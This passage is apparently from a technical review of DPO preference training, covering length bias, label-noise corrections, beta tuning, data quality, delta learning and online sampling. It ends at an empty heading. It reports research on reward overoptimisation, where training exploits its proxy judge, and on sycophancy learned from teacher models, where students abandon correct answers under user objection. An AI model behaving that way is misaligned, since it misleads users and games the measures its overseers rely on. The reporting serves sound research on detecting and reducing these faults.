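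The case for averaging is strongest when answers are very long. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) trained a small mathematics model on reasoning traces of up to 65,536 tokens. At 0.02 per token, a 10,000-token difference in length would give one answer a lead of 200, far more than any difference in quality. They therefore used the mean log-ratio with β at 5. When they allowed 128,000 tokens per problem, the DPO stage improved all seven mathematics scores by 4 to 9 points. At 64,000 tokens, three scores rose and four fell.

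Those gains come from the whole stage, so they don't show how much the average contributed. On the BeyondAIME problems, doubling the limit added 2 points before DPO and 14 points after it, which suggests that the traces also became longer. The comparison is rough because other evaluation settings differed between the two limits. Developers may want longer traces from a model that solves hard problems.

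### When the raters like long answers

Changing the loss can keep training from exaggerating a preference for length, but it can't show whether that preference was mistaken. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examined why GPT-4 favours long answers when it acts as a judge. Repeating an answer three times made it lose more often than the original, so the judge was not rewarding length alone. It preferred detailed answers to concise ones, as Dubois and colleagues had also found. Hu and colleagues conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers usually contain more information.

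They then compared Tülu 2 models with and without DPO, at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, against reference answers of similar length. DPO still improved the models, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval, so length explains only part of the apparent gain.

A length penalty helps if raters merely mistook length for effort, but it removes something valuable if users want the extra information. The same labels fit both explanations, so choosing the penalty's strength, α, means deciding how much detail users should get. New pairs in which both answers are the same length, or the preferred answer is the shorter one, can give the model evidence about which explanation is right.

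### Labels flipped at random

Raters also make plain mistakes. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that chance flips every label with the same known probability ε, below one half. Write L for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and L_rev for the loss with the label reversed. Their robust loss is

[(1 − ε) · L − ε · L_rev] / (1 − 2ε)

Now let L_true be the loss under the correct label and L_false the loss under the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − ε) · L_true − ε · L_false. With probability ε it is wrong, and the numerator is (1 − ε) · L_false − ε · L_true. In the average over both cases, the L_false terms cancel, leaving

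[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · L_true = (1 − 2ε) · L_true

Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L_true, the loss with clean labels. The robust loss is therefore unbiased (right on average), though it can be wrong for any single pair.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, looks similar but has a plus sign: (1 − ε) · L + ε · L_rev. Since L_rev − L is just the margin m, the two losses simplify to

robust: L − m · ε/(1 − 2ε)

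conservative: L + m · ε

Robust DPO encourages larger margins to make up for the shrinkage that label errors cause, while conservative DPO discourages larger margins. Suppose raters would prefer A to B 90% of the time if they made no errors, and random errors then flip 20% of the labels. With unlimited data on this comparison, the losses give the following results.

| Loss and labels | Win rate fitted for A | Margin |
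|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 90% | 2.20 |
| DPO, noisy labels | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO, noisy labels | 64% | 0.59 |
| Robust DPO, noisy labels | 90% | 2.20 |

All of them still rank A first. Random errors at a constant rate weaken the preferences a model learns, but with enough data they don't reverse any. For two answers of nearly equal quality, the errors multiply DPO's margin by 1 − 2ε, which is 0.6 here. Multiplying β by 0.6 as well would let the policy move as far as it would with clean labels, so a developer who retunes β may already have much of the benefit of the robust loss.

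Noise also makes data less informative, and the formula can't undo that. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy class and well-covered data, that the error in the learned policy is at most proportional to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. To keep this bound where it would be without errors, a developer needs 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

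In practice, most pairs in a real dataset also appear only once, so the errors have to cancel across different pairs. On a single pair, the robust loss keeps falling indefinitely as the margin grows, whether or not the label is right, so a flexible model could move very far from the reference model. Conservative DPO's loss on a single pair has a minimum, which is at a margin of 1.39 when the flip rate is 20%, and it rises beyond that. Conservative DPO is biased, but it is the safer choice when a model can memorise its training pairs.

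Nobody knows the true flip rate of a real dataset, so Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation. If the held-out labels contain the same errors, the plain DPO loss on them would favour a rate of zero, because plain DPO fits noisy labels best. Tuning ε properly therefore takes some labels that the developer trusts, or another judge. In their experiments on film reviews and on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, they added noise by flipping labels at random, as the formula assumes. Plain DPO got much worse when they added a lot of noise, and the robust loss held up better than either plain or conservative DPO.

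### Errors concentrated on one kind of prompt

Real mistakes are often less evenly spread. Suppose 90% of a dataset is ordinary prompts, where 5% of the labels are wrong. The other 10% is questions about medicines, where raters favour confident answers over accurate ones and 80% of the labels are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%, and a developer who measured it exactly would set ε to 0.125.

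If a share q of the labels favours the better answer, robust DPO fits a win rate of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

for that answer. In the example, where the better answer ought to win every time, the losses would fit these win rates for it:

| Prompts | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 84% | 110% |
| Medicines | 20% | 28% | 10% |

On ordinary prompts, the robust loss would widen the margin without limit, because no margin can produce a win rate of 110%. On the medical prompts, it makes the model more confident in the inaccurate answers.

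No other constant rate would help, because for every ε below one half, the fitted win rate is above one half exactly when q is. The formula therefore can't change which answer comes out ahead, and only moves the fitted win rate further from one half, in the direction most raters chose. Conservative DPO moves it closer to one half, which limits the harm but still leaves the wrong answer ahead.

Setting a separate error rate ε for each kind of prompt would work in principle. An ε of 0.8 for the medical prompts gives a fitted win rate of 100%, since it amounts to reversing the labels. But choosing that value requires knowing that most of those labels are wrong, which can't be learned from the labels alone. The formula also couldn't detect a widespread preference among raters for answers that agree with the user.

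Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, also doubt that assumed noise models such as a fixed flip rate are realistic. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from an estimate q of how likely each stored preference is, and trains against the worst value within a distance of

√(ρ · q · (1 − q))

where ρ sets the amount of caution. With ρ at 0.04, and a model that already leans the same way as the raters, a 60% preference counts as 50% and a 95% preference as 91%. Weak verdicts thus lose nearly all their influence, while strong ones keep most of theirs. Kim and colleagues report that this held up better under noisy labels than plain DPO, both on UltraFeedback and on a simulated task from an Indian maternal health programme.

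This describes unsure raters better. It does little about raters who are sure and wrong, because a 95% preference for the inaccurate answer also keeps almost all its weight. DPO-PRO also needs estimates of these preferences, and if a new judge supplies them, the method changes more than the loss.

### Quality that rises and then falls

Even with good labels, training can go on for too long. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this in classic RLHF. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used one reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second on its labels. They then optimised against the second model and tracked the first model's scores for the results.

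DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to escape. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does not. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate first rose as the policy moved away from the reference model and then fell. A formula from the earlier work on RLHF fits these curves well:

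win rate ≈ d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the exact form matters less than the fact that the curve rises and then falls.

Runs with a loose constraint mostly did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and declined almost at once. IPO, whose squared loss has a target gap, stayed closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. IPO is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tune β, although the comparisons of tuned losses found no lasting advantage for it.

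Length accounts for part of the problem. In one of Park and colleagues' dialogue runs, DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (one pass through the data). Its win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the length penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. But in the 2024 scaling study, the quality of the 2.8-billion-parameter summarising model still rose and then fell with the same penalty, so removing one shortcut evidently leaves others. According to the study, the penalty may even have made the decline worse.

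In the same study, Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against the drop in the chosen answers' log-ratios and found another hump-shaped curve, with models improving at first as the chosen answers became less likely and getting worse only after a certain point. They point out that some drop is expected because the reference model has usually just been through SFT on the chosen answers, so a policy that moves away from it in any direction will tend to make those answers less likely.

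### Stopping early and adjusting beta

The simplest repair is early stopping, in which a developer saves several copies of the model during training and keeps the best. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's win rate and either its loss or how often its implicit reward ranked pairs correctly. IPO was a partial exception, but only because larger models did better on both counts. To find the best copy, the developer therefore has to sample answers from each one and have them judged.

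A higher β also limits the damage, but it keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The chi-squared penalty discussed with the proofs applies the same idea more strictly. Several newer methods instead change the constraint during training. TR-DPO periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy or blends the two, and β-DPO adjusts β for each batch of pairs.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, set β separately for every pair. Their method, ε-DPO (where ε is the size of a small change in β, not a flip rate), estimates what the policy would look like if β were slightly lower or slightly higher:

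1. For a lower β, it moves the model's token scores a little further from the reference model's. For a higher β, it moves them a little closer.
2. It checks how each move changes the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers.
3. If the gap grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower β. If it grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same.
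4. After each step, the average of the values just used becomes the new starting point.

DPO already computes both sets of scores, so this needs no additional passes through either model.

On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO, and 42.8% and 43.5% for two versions of TR-DPO. On Mistral 7B Instruct, ε-DPO reached 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. Its gains over DPO were smaller on Arena-Hard (4.1 points with Llama and 0.9 with Mistral), and with Llama it did no better than DPO on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues copied the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so some of the difference may come from tuning or setup.

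A separate experiment addresses over-optimisation more directly. Lee and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on the Helpful and Harmless dialogues at four starting values of β, and compared win rates with KL divergence from the original model. The best ε-DPO model beat the best DPO model. TR-DPO moved further from the original model than ε-DPO did, and performed worse at the same distance. Adjusting β can therefore improve answers without moving the model further, at least as measured by the small judge model that scored them.

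It is less clear that ε-DPO works by finding the right pairs. It tends to raise β where the model is unsure which answer is better, which also increases those pairs' influence on training. β-DPO does roughly the opposite, raising β where the margins are large, and it also scored higher than plain DPO. If two opposite rules both help, much of the benefit may come from letting β move away from a poor fixed value. A developer should therefore first test how much an ordinary search over β and the stopping point improves results.

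## Experiments that change the data and keep the loss

If tuning the loss doesn't improve results enough, a developer can replace the answers in the preference pairs. Good answers usually cost more to produce than bad ones, so it matters whether training benefits more from improving the chosen answers or from making the rejected ones worse.

### Changing one answer at a time

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, built datasets that differed only in the quality of one answer per pair. They gathered answers from several models for 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and sorted five per prompt into tiers from best to worst. They then ran DPO with the same settings on different combinations of tiers, always starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The results depend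 on the reward model's scores, which were not part of the original dataset.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average gap in reward score | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | worst | 3.6 | 25.8% |
| medium | worst | 4.4 | 26.7% |
| high | worst | 5.3 | 30.9% |
| best | worst | 7.6 | 36.5% |
| best | low | 4.0 | 34.5% |
| best | medium | 3.3 | 34.2% |
| best | high | 2.3 | 33.6% |

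The SFT model started with a win rate of 12.7%. Improving the chosen answer from low to best added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst added only 2.9, even though it widened the gap more. The first and fifth rows have nearly the same gap, but their win rates differ by almost 9 points. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, the same two changes added 5.7 and 1.3 points.

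In a second experiment, the team kept every chosen answer and replaced only the rejected ones. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers from 1.9 to 3.5 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. When they held the gap roughly constant and improved both answers, the win rate rose by 7 to 9 points.

These large effects appear mostly in chat. Raising the quality of the chosen answer from low to best added only 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Chat scores also come from a judge model, which may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model, so part of the gain could reflect agreement between the two. But the same change added 6.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and has fixed answers.

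### What DPO learns from two sources of answers

Pan and colleagues also worked out which policy DPO converges to when the chosen and rejected answers come from two separate sources. Write w(y) for the probability that the chosen source gives answer y, and l(y) for the probability that the rejected source does. If the two sources answer independently, a pair with A chosen over B turns up with probability w(A) · l(B), and a pair with B chosen over A with probability w(B) · l(A). The odds that A is the chosen one are therefore

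[w(A)/l(A)] / [w(B)/l(B)]

DPO fits its margin to the logarithm of these odds, which makes the implicit reward of an answer log(w(y)/l(y)), apart from a constant. The resulting policy is

π(y) proportional to ref(y) · (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β)

This holds even if the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, though the policy must be flexible enough to fit the ratio. The formula contains no measure of quality, so DPO favours anything that is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, regardless of why.

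The formula suggests why the rejected answers matter less. Where w is close to zero, the ratio usually is too, so it makes little difference which bad answers the rejected source gives. Pan and colleagues also conclude that the chosen answers limit how well the policy can perform. If β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected answers, the formula reduces to w, so the policy copies the chosen source exactly.

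That ceiling disappears at lower values of β. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time and the chosen source gives one 30% of the time. With β at 1, the trained policy also reaches 30%. With β at 0.1, the value used in these experiments, the formula gives 98%. Real training stops long before it fits the formula exactly, but the theorem allows a model to become better than the answers it learned from.

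A second theorem covers the case where the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. DPO then behaves much like SFT on the chosen answers. Early in training, all pairs have about equal weight in the gradient. Lowering the probability of the policy's own samples with equal weight has no effect on average, because the probabilities must add up to one. Only the term that raises the probability of the chosen answers remains, along with a weak KL penalty.

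The team's comparison with SFT supports this. SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers had a 35.8% win rate, close to the 36.5% for DPO on stored best-over-worst pairs and the 37.6% for DPO with newly written rejected answers, so most of the chat gain came from copying good answers. Stored rejected answers still helped on other benchmarks. DPO on the best-over-worst pairs scored 62.2% on TruthfulQA, compared with 57.1% for SFT, and 77.4% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 74.1% for SFT.

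A third theorem states that DPO cannot change the probability of an answer that neither source ever gives. The proof treats each answer's log-ratio as a separate adjustable number, so the result doesn't carry over to a neural network, where training on some answers also changes the probabilities of others.

### Learning from two weak models

If DPO learns from the ratio between two sources, a model might improve even when both sources are worse than it is. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, on the condition that the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. The formula shows how this could work in the following example, where the chosen source gives good answers half as often as the model already does.

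| Kind of answer | Model before training | Chosen source | Rejected source | Ratio | Model after DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 20% | 10% | 2 | 58% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 36% |
| Poor | 10% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 5% |

SFT on the chosen answers would lower the share of good answers towards 20%, whereas DPO raises it to 58% because good answers are twice as common in the chosen source as in the rejected one.

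Geng and colleagues first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 per answer on average. After SFT on answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It had learned to write more headings but not when to stop. Reversing the pairs brought the average down to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers left the initial average almost unchanged.

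Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.9 on eight tests of general ability. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average to 64.3, reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The differences are small, but the scores are in the predicted order.

The largest experiment rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3. In the original recipe, a pool of strong models answers 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers for about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models in one family and always marked the larger model's answer as chosen. They report averages over eleven tests.

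| Pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu 3 8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| none (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| original Tülu 3 pairs | various stronger models | 63.0 |

The new pairs required new answers and knowledge of which model had more parameters, but no judge or strong model. GPT-4o's labels matched the labels based on model size for 80.5% of the best-performing pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average of 62.9, so using the judge did not improve the average on these tests.

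The teachers' average scores understate how strong they were. Qwen 2.5 3B solved 63.1% of the problems in MATH, twice as many as Tülu's 31.2%, so Tülu's improvement there to 42.6% could be ordinary learning from a better model. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model provides cleaner evidence that a model can learn from a weaker teacher, because it scored below Tülu on GSM8K (66.2% against 76.0%), on IFEval (44.2% against 71.3%) and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects (59.7% against 66.1%). Training on its answers still raised Tülu's scores to 79.8%, 72.5% and 67.4%, respectively.

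Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose behaviour depends on the direction of its weights. Training moves the student's weights along the difference between the stronger and the weaker teacher's weights. That difference points partly towards the correct weights, however bad both teachers are. It also contains the teachers' errors, but when there are many weights, random errors are unlikely to align with the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 weights. The proof assumes the teachers' errors are random, but two models from the same family may differ in systematic ways unrelated to quality.

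### How far the two findings agree

Both teams started from the same Tülu checkpoint and largely agree about the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Tülu's average score rose with the gap between chosen and rejected ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. This fits the finding that worse rejected answers add little once the two answers clearly differ.

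The two studies disagree more about the chosen answers. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered up to roughly the level of the model being trained and hardly at all beyond it. Pan and colleagues found that chat scores kept rising with the quality of the chosen answers, up to the best tier. The choice of tests explains part of this difference. Geng and colleagues averaged over mostly fixed-answer tests, and Pan and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen answers made little difference on one such test, GSM8K.

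But it can't be the whole explanation, because the weak Qwen pairs also raised Tülu's AlpacaEval score from 12.2 to 36.1, while the original pairs raised it to 32.8. How the answers were selected probably matters too. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, so each answer in their top tier reflects a separate judgement. Geng and colleagues improved the chosen answers by using a larger model for all prompts, which adds no such judgement. A developer without a judge can therefore make substantial gains with two models of unequal strength, and one with a good judge should use it to find better chosen answers.

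The better answer in a pair can also be too advanced for the model to learn from. Only two of the 21 datasets left Tülu worse than before. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. Preferred and rejected answers alike lost probability during training, as in the experiments on likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both answers are much better than the model's own, lowering the probability of one suppresses good behaviour. The quality gaps in these pairs were probably small too, so the experiment doesn't establish that difficulty was the cause. Such pairs can be filtered out without a judge if there is a record of which model wrote each answer.

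The Allen Institute used delta learning in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues found that imitating Qwen3 32B's reasoning traces through further SFT made their reasoning model worse. When they instead paired answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B and ran DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on ten tests rose from 70.1 to 72.7. Its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench rose from 67.8 to 75.1, while IFEval fell by 2 points. The benefit lasted through a further stage of reinforcement learning. In single evaluation runs, the average reached 74.1 when that stage started from the DPO model and 71.9 when it started from the SFT model.

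Unlike the Tülu experiment, this recipe relies on a teacher much larger than the 7-billion-parameter student. It is evidence that after copying strong answers has stopped helping, a model can still learn from them by contrasting them with other answers. It doesn't test whether weak answers would have been enough.

### What else separates two models

Two models differ in more than quality. If the larger one also uses more bullet points, the ratio w/l rewards bullet points. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well such a feature gives away the label. If the chosen model's answers have the feature with probability p and the rejected model's with probability q, someone who looks only at that feature can identify the chosen answer with accuracy

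1/2 + |p − q|/2

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points predict the label with 75% accuracy. More pairs from the same two models would not change this. The accuracy can be higher within one kind of prompt, because two related models may format mathematics differently and everything else alike. In a pool of many models, one that often uses bullet points will supply the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so bullet points stop predicting the label unless better models do use them more.

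To test whether this matters, the team took the preference data of OLMo 2 1B, which consists of answers from many models, judged by an AI. They kept the prompts and replaced the answers, creating several datasets that each used a different pair of models from the same family. The original data raised the model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, from 38.8, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. On IFEval, the original data raised the score by 7.8 points and the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.3.

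The training records suggest that the models learned a shortcut. Models trained on single pairs learned to rank the chosen answer first much more reliably than models trained on the original data, a difference of about 27%, yet did worse on the tests. Length was one obvious cue, since Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. But every run used a version of DPO that corrects for length by averaging over tokens, and OLMo 2 pairs with almost no difference in length also did poorly. For two pairs of models, the team trained a simple classifier on eleven formatting features of answers to GSM8K problems. It separated chosen from rejected answers with scores of 83% and 100%, where chance would be 50%.

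Switching from two models to a judged pool changes both the variety of models producing the answers and the source of the labels. To separate these two effects, Curci and colleagues took answers from nine models and labeled them without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark results and always marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen.

| Model trained | Average gain, one pair of models | Average gain, nine models |
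|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Variety helped three of the four models, though all of them still scored well below the results from the judged data. The benefit was clearest on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B went from no gain to a gain of 9.1 points. Some of that improvement may come from better teachers, because the team used IFEval both to rank the nine models and to test the trained ones. The team also didn't remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that formatting caused the poor results is indirect.

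These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who trained OLMo 2 7B on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. That raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the original judged pairs did. The two studies used different teachers, students and tests, and Curci and colleagues did not try Geng's pair of teachers. Curci's students had up to 8 billion parameters, so the small size of OLMo 2 1B can't be the only reason for the difference. Until someone repeats one team's experiment in the other's setting, a developer should treat a single pair of models as a cheap option to test against a judged or at least varied dataset.

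### A fault that changing the loss did not remove

The hidden differences between two models can include behaviour more important than formatting. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how readily models abandon a correct answer under pressure. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, from asking whether the model was sure to demanding that it admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases where the model switched to a wrong answer.

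In the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. About half of the DPO data consists of delta-learning pairs, in which the chosen answer comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, while training on the GPT-4.1-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

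The larger Qwen model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. To test whether this difference caused the students' sycophancy, Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers with different teachers and trained 15 student models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. When they kept the original answers but reversed every label, the student's rate fell to 0.6%. The student had learned the difference between its teachers, as the formula for two sources predicts, and applied it to a kind of conversation that was rare in the data.

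The study also varied the loss, which allows a direct comparison between changing the data and changing the loss. The team trained the same SFT model on the same pairs with KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO (Anchored Preference Optimization).

| Change | Effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Six other preference losses, same pairs | as high as with DPO, or higher |
| SFT on the chosen answers only | less than half of DPO's increase |
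| Only the GPT-judged pairs | less than half of DPO's increase |
| Delta pairs with reversed labels | 0.6%, far below the SFT model |

No preference loss helped. Switching to SFT was the only change of objective that did, and it worked by ignoring the rejected answers, which also removed the contrast that makes delta learning useful. Reversing the labels can help diagnose the problem but doesn't fix it, because it trains the model to prefer the worse answers. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, training on reversed pairs lowered general test scores.

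The data contained little sycophancy to filter out. Only 4% of it has more than one turn, and only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact, none of them with a sycophantic reply. Within individual pairs, the labels favoured accuracy. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two answers accepted a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

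Blank and colleagues therefore tried a method that uses the change in the model's internal activations between SFT and DPO on the test questions. It selects the training pairs whose two answers differ in the same direction as that change. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs selected this way had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 made almost no difference. A second method selects pairs that a prompt describing the target behaviour would make more likely, but the 25,000 pairs it selected were hardly more harmful than a random subset. About 75,000 randomly chosen delta pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset and still have the problem.

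Changing which models wrote the answers had a much larger effect. The original Tülu 3 preference data uses answers from a pool of models, rated by a judge, and DPO on it slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu prompts but took the answers from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the sycophancy rate rose to more than double its level after SFT. This swap removed both the judge and the variety of models, so it doesn't show which of the two had kept sycophancy lower. They think variety matters because a single very sycophantic model is less likely to have written all the chosen answers when they come from a pool. They tested only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one form of sycophancy.

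The usual evaluations would not have revealed the fault, because none of them tests whether the model stands by a correct answer. According to Ettinger and colleagues, the same DPO stage raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 21.8% to 43.3% and its MATH score from 65.1% to 79.6%, while its safety score stayed about the same. Measuring the two teachers before generating any pairs would have given a warning and takes only 11,000 short conversations per model, but developers can run such a check only for faults that someone has thought to look for.

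## Experiments that compare stored answers with fresh ones

A developer can have the model in training write new answers as it improves and send them to a judge, instead of taking answers from other models. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps by varying how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers.

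### Refreshing the model that writes the answers

They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. A separate copy of the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and after a set number of training steps they overwrote that copy with the current policy. In the offline run they never updated the copy, so every answer came from the model as it was before training. Those answers were on-policy at the first step and grew steadily more out of date.

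For chat, the prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the known one, and each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution, both picked at random. Problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect produced no pair.

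| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 27.3% | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.2% | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | unstable | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| DPO, refreshed every step | 83.1% | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO, refreshed every step | 75.2% | 58.1% | 38.8% |

Offline DPO achieved a little less than half of the possible gain in chat and a little more than half on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. In mathematics, the exact interval between refreshes made little difference, and waiting 100 steps did no harm. In chat, training became unstable with an interval of 100 steps, which is about three passes through the 1,000 training prompts. Long intervals save time because the copy can answer all the prompts for the next interval in parallel.

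The choice of loss mattered much less once the answers were fresh. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt and rewards each according to how its score compares with the group's average, did about as well as DPO in mathematics and somewhat worse on AlpacaEval. In mathematics, DPO did not clearly benefit from adding an SFT term to the loss, pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, or mixing in the GRPO loss. The SFT term had little to correct because the chosen answers lost hardly any probability in these runs.

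One weakness of the mathematics comparison is that the refreshed DPO runs also updated the reference model, which changes the loss, while the offline run kept it fixed. The GRPO run reached 58.1% with a fixed reference, so the update probably isn't the main reason for the gain. The chat runs all kept the original reference model.

### More labels or fresher ones

Refreshing also brings in more labels. The chat runs lasted 1,500 steps with 32 prompts each, so training used 48,000 pairs and returned to each of the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. A refreshed run gets new answers and new scores each time. Lanchantin and colleagues don't state whether the offline run also got new answers and scores, using the frozen copy, or reused one pair per prompt. If it reused one pair per prompt, it had 1,000 labelled pairs to learn from, and the refreshed runs had up to 48 times as many.

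Kim and colleagues, whose coverage theorems predict a benefit from sampling, described their stored data more precisely. They trained two versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise forum posts. One made five passes over a single batch of its own answers, and the other made one pass over each of five successive batches. The same reward model labelled all the answers, and the team repeated the experiment five times. The win rate kept rising with new batches, but with the single batch it levelled off early and fell after the first pass.

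The difference was smaller in chat with Llama 3 8B Instruct. Three passes over stored pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds of new answers brought it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%. On six fixed-answer tests, each method scored higher on three. But in both experiments, every new batch of answers also came with new labels, so by the end the on-policy chat model had learned from three times as many judgements as the model trained on stored pairs.

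A comparison in Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), *Humanline*, comes closest to holding the number of labels fixed. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on either about 10,000 stored pairs or about as many new ones, updating the model that wrote the new answers every 1,024 prompts. They used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst answers for both datasets. DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 18.1% with stored pairs and 25.0% with new ones, so fresh answers helped without more pairs. (These scores are lower than those of Kim and colleagues partly because the judge was a different model, GPT-4.1.) In the run with new pairs, they also updated the reference model at every refresh, which changed the loss, so some of the 7-point gain may come from that change.

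Fresh answers can help even without labels, as in Song and colleagues' HyPO. Together, these results make it unlikely that extra labels explain the whole advantage of fresh answers, though the labels probably explain part of the very large chat gain in the Llama 3.1 experiment.

### Gains that partly reflect the judge

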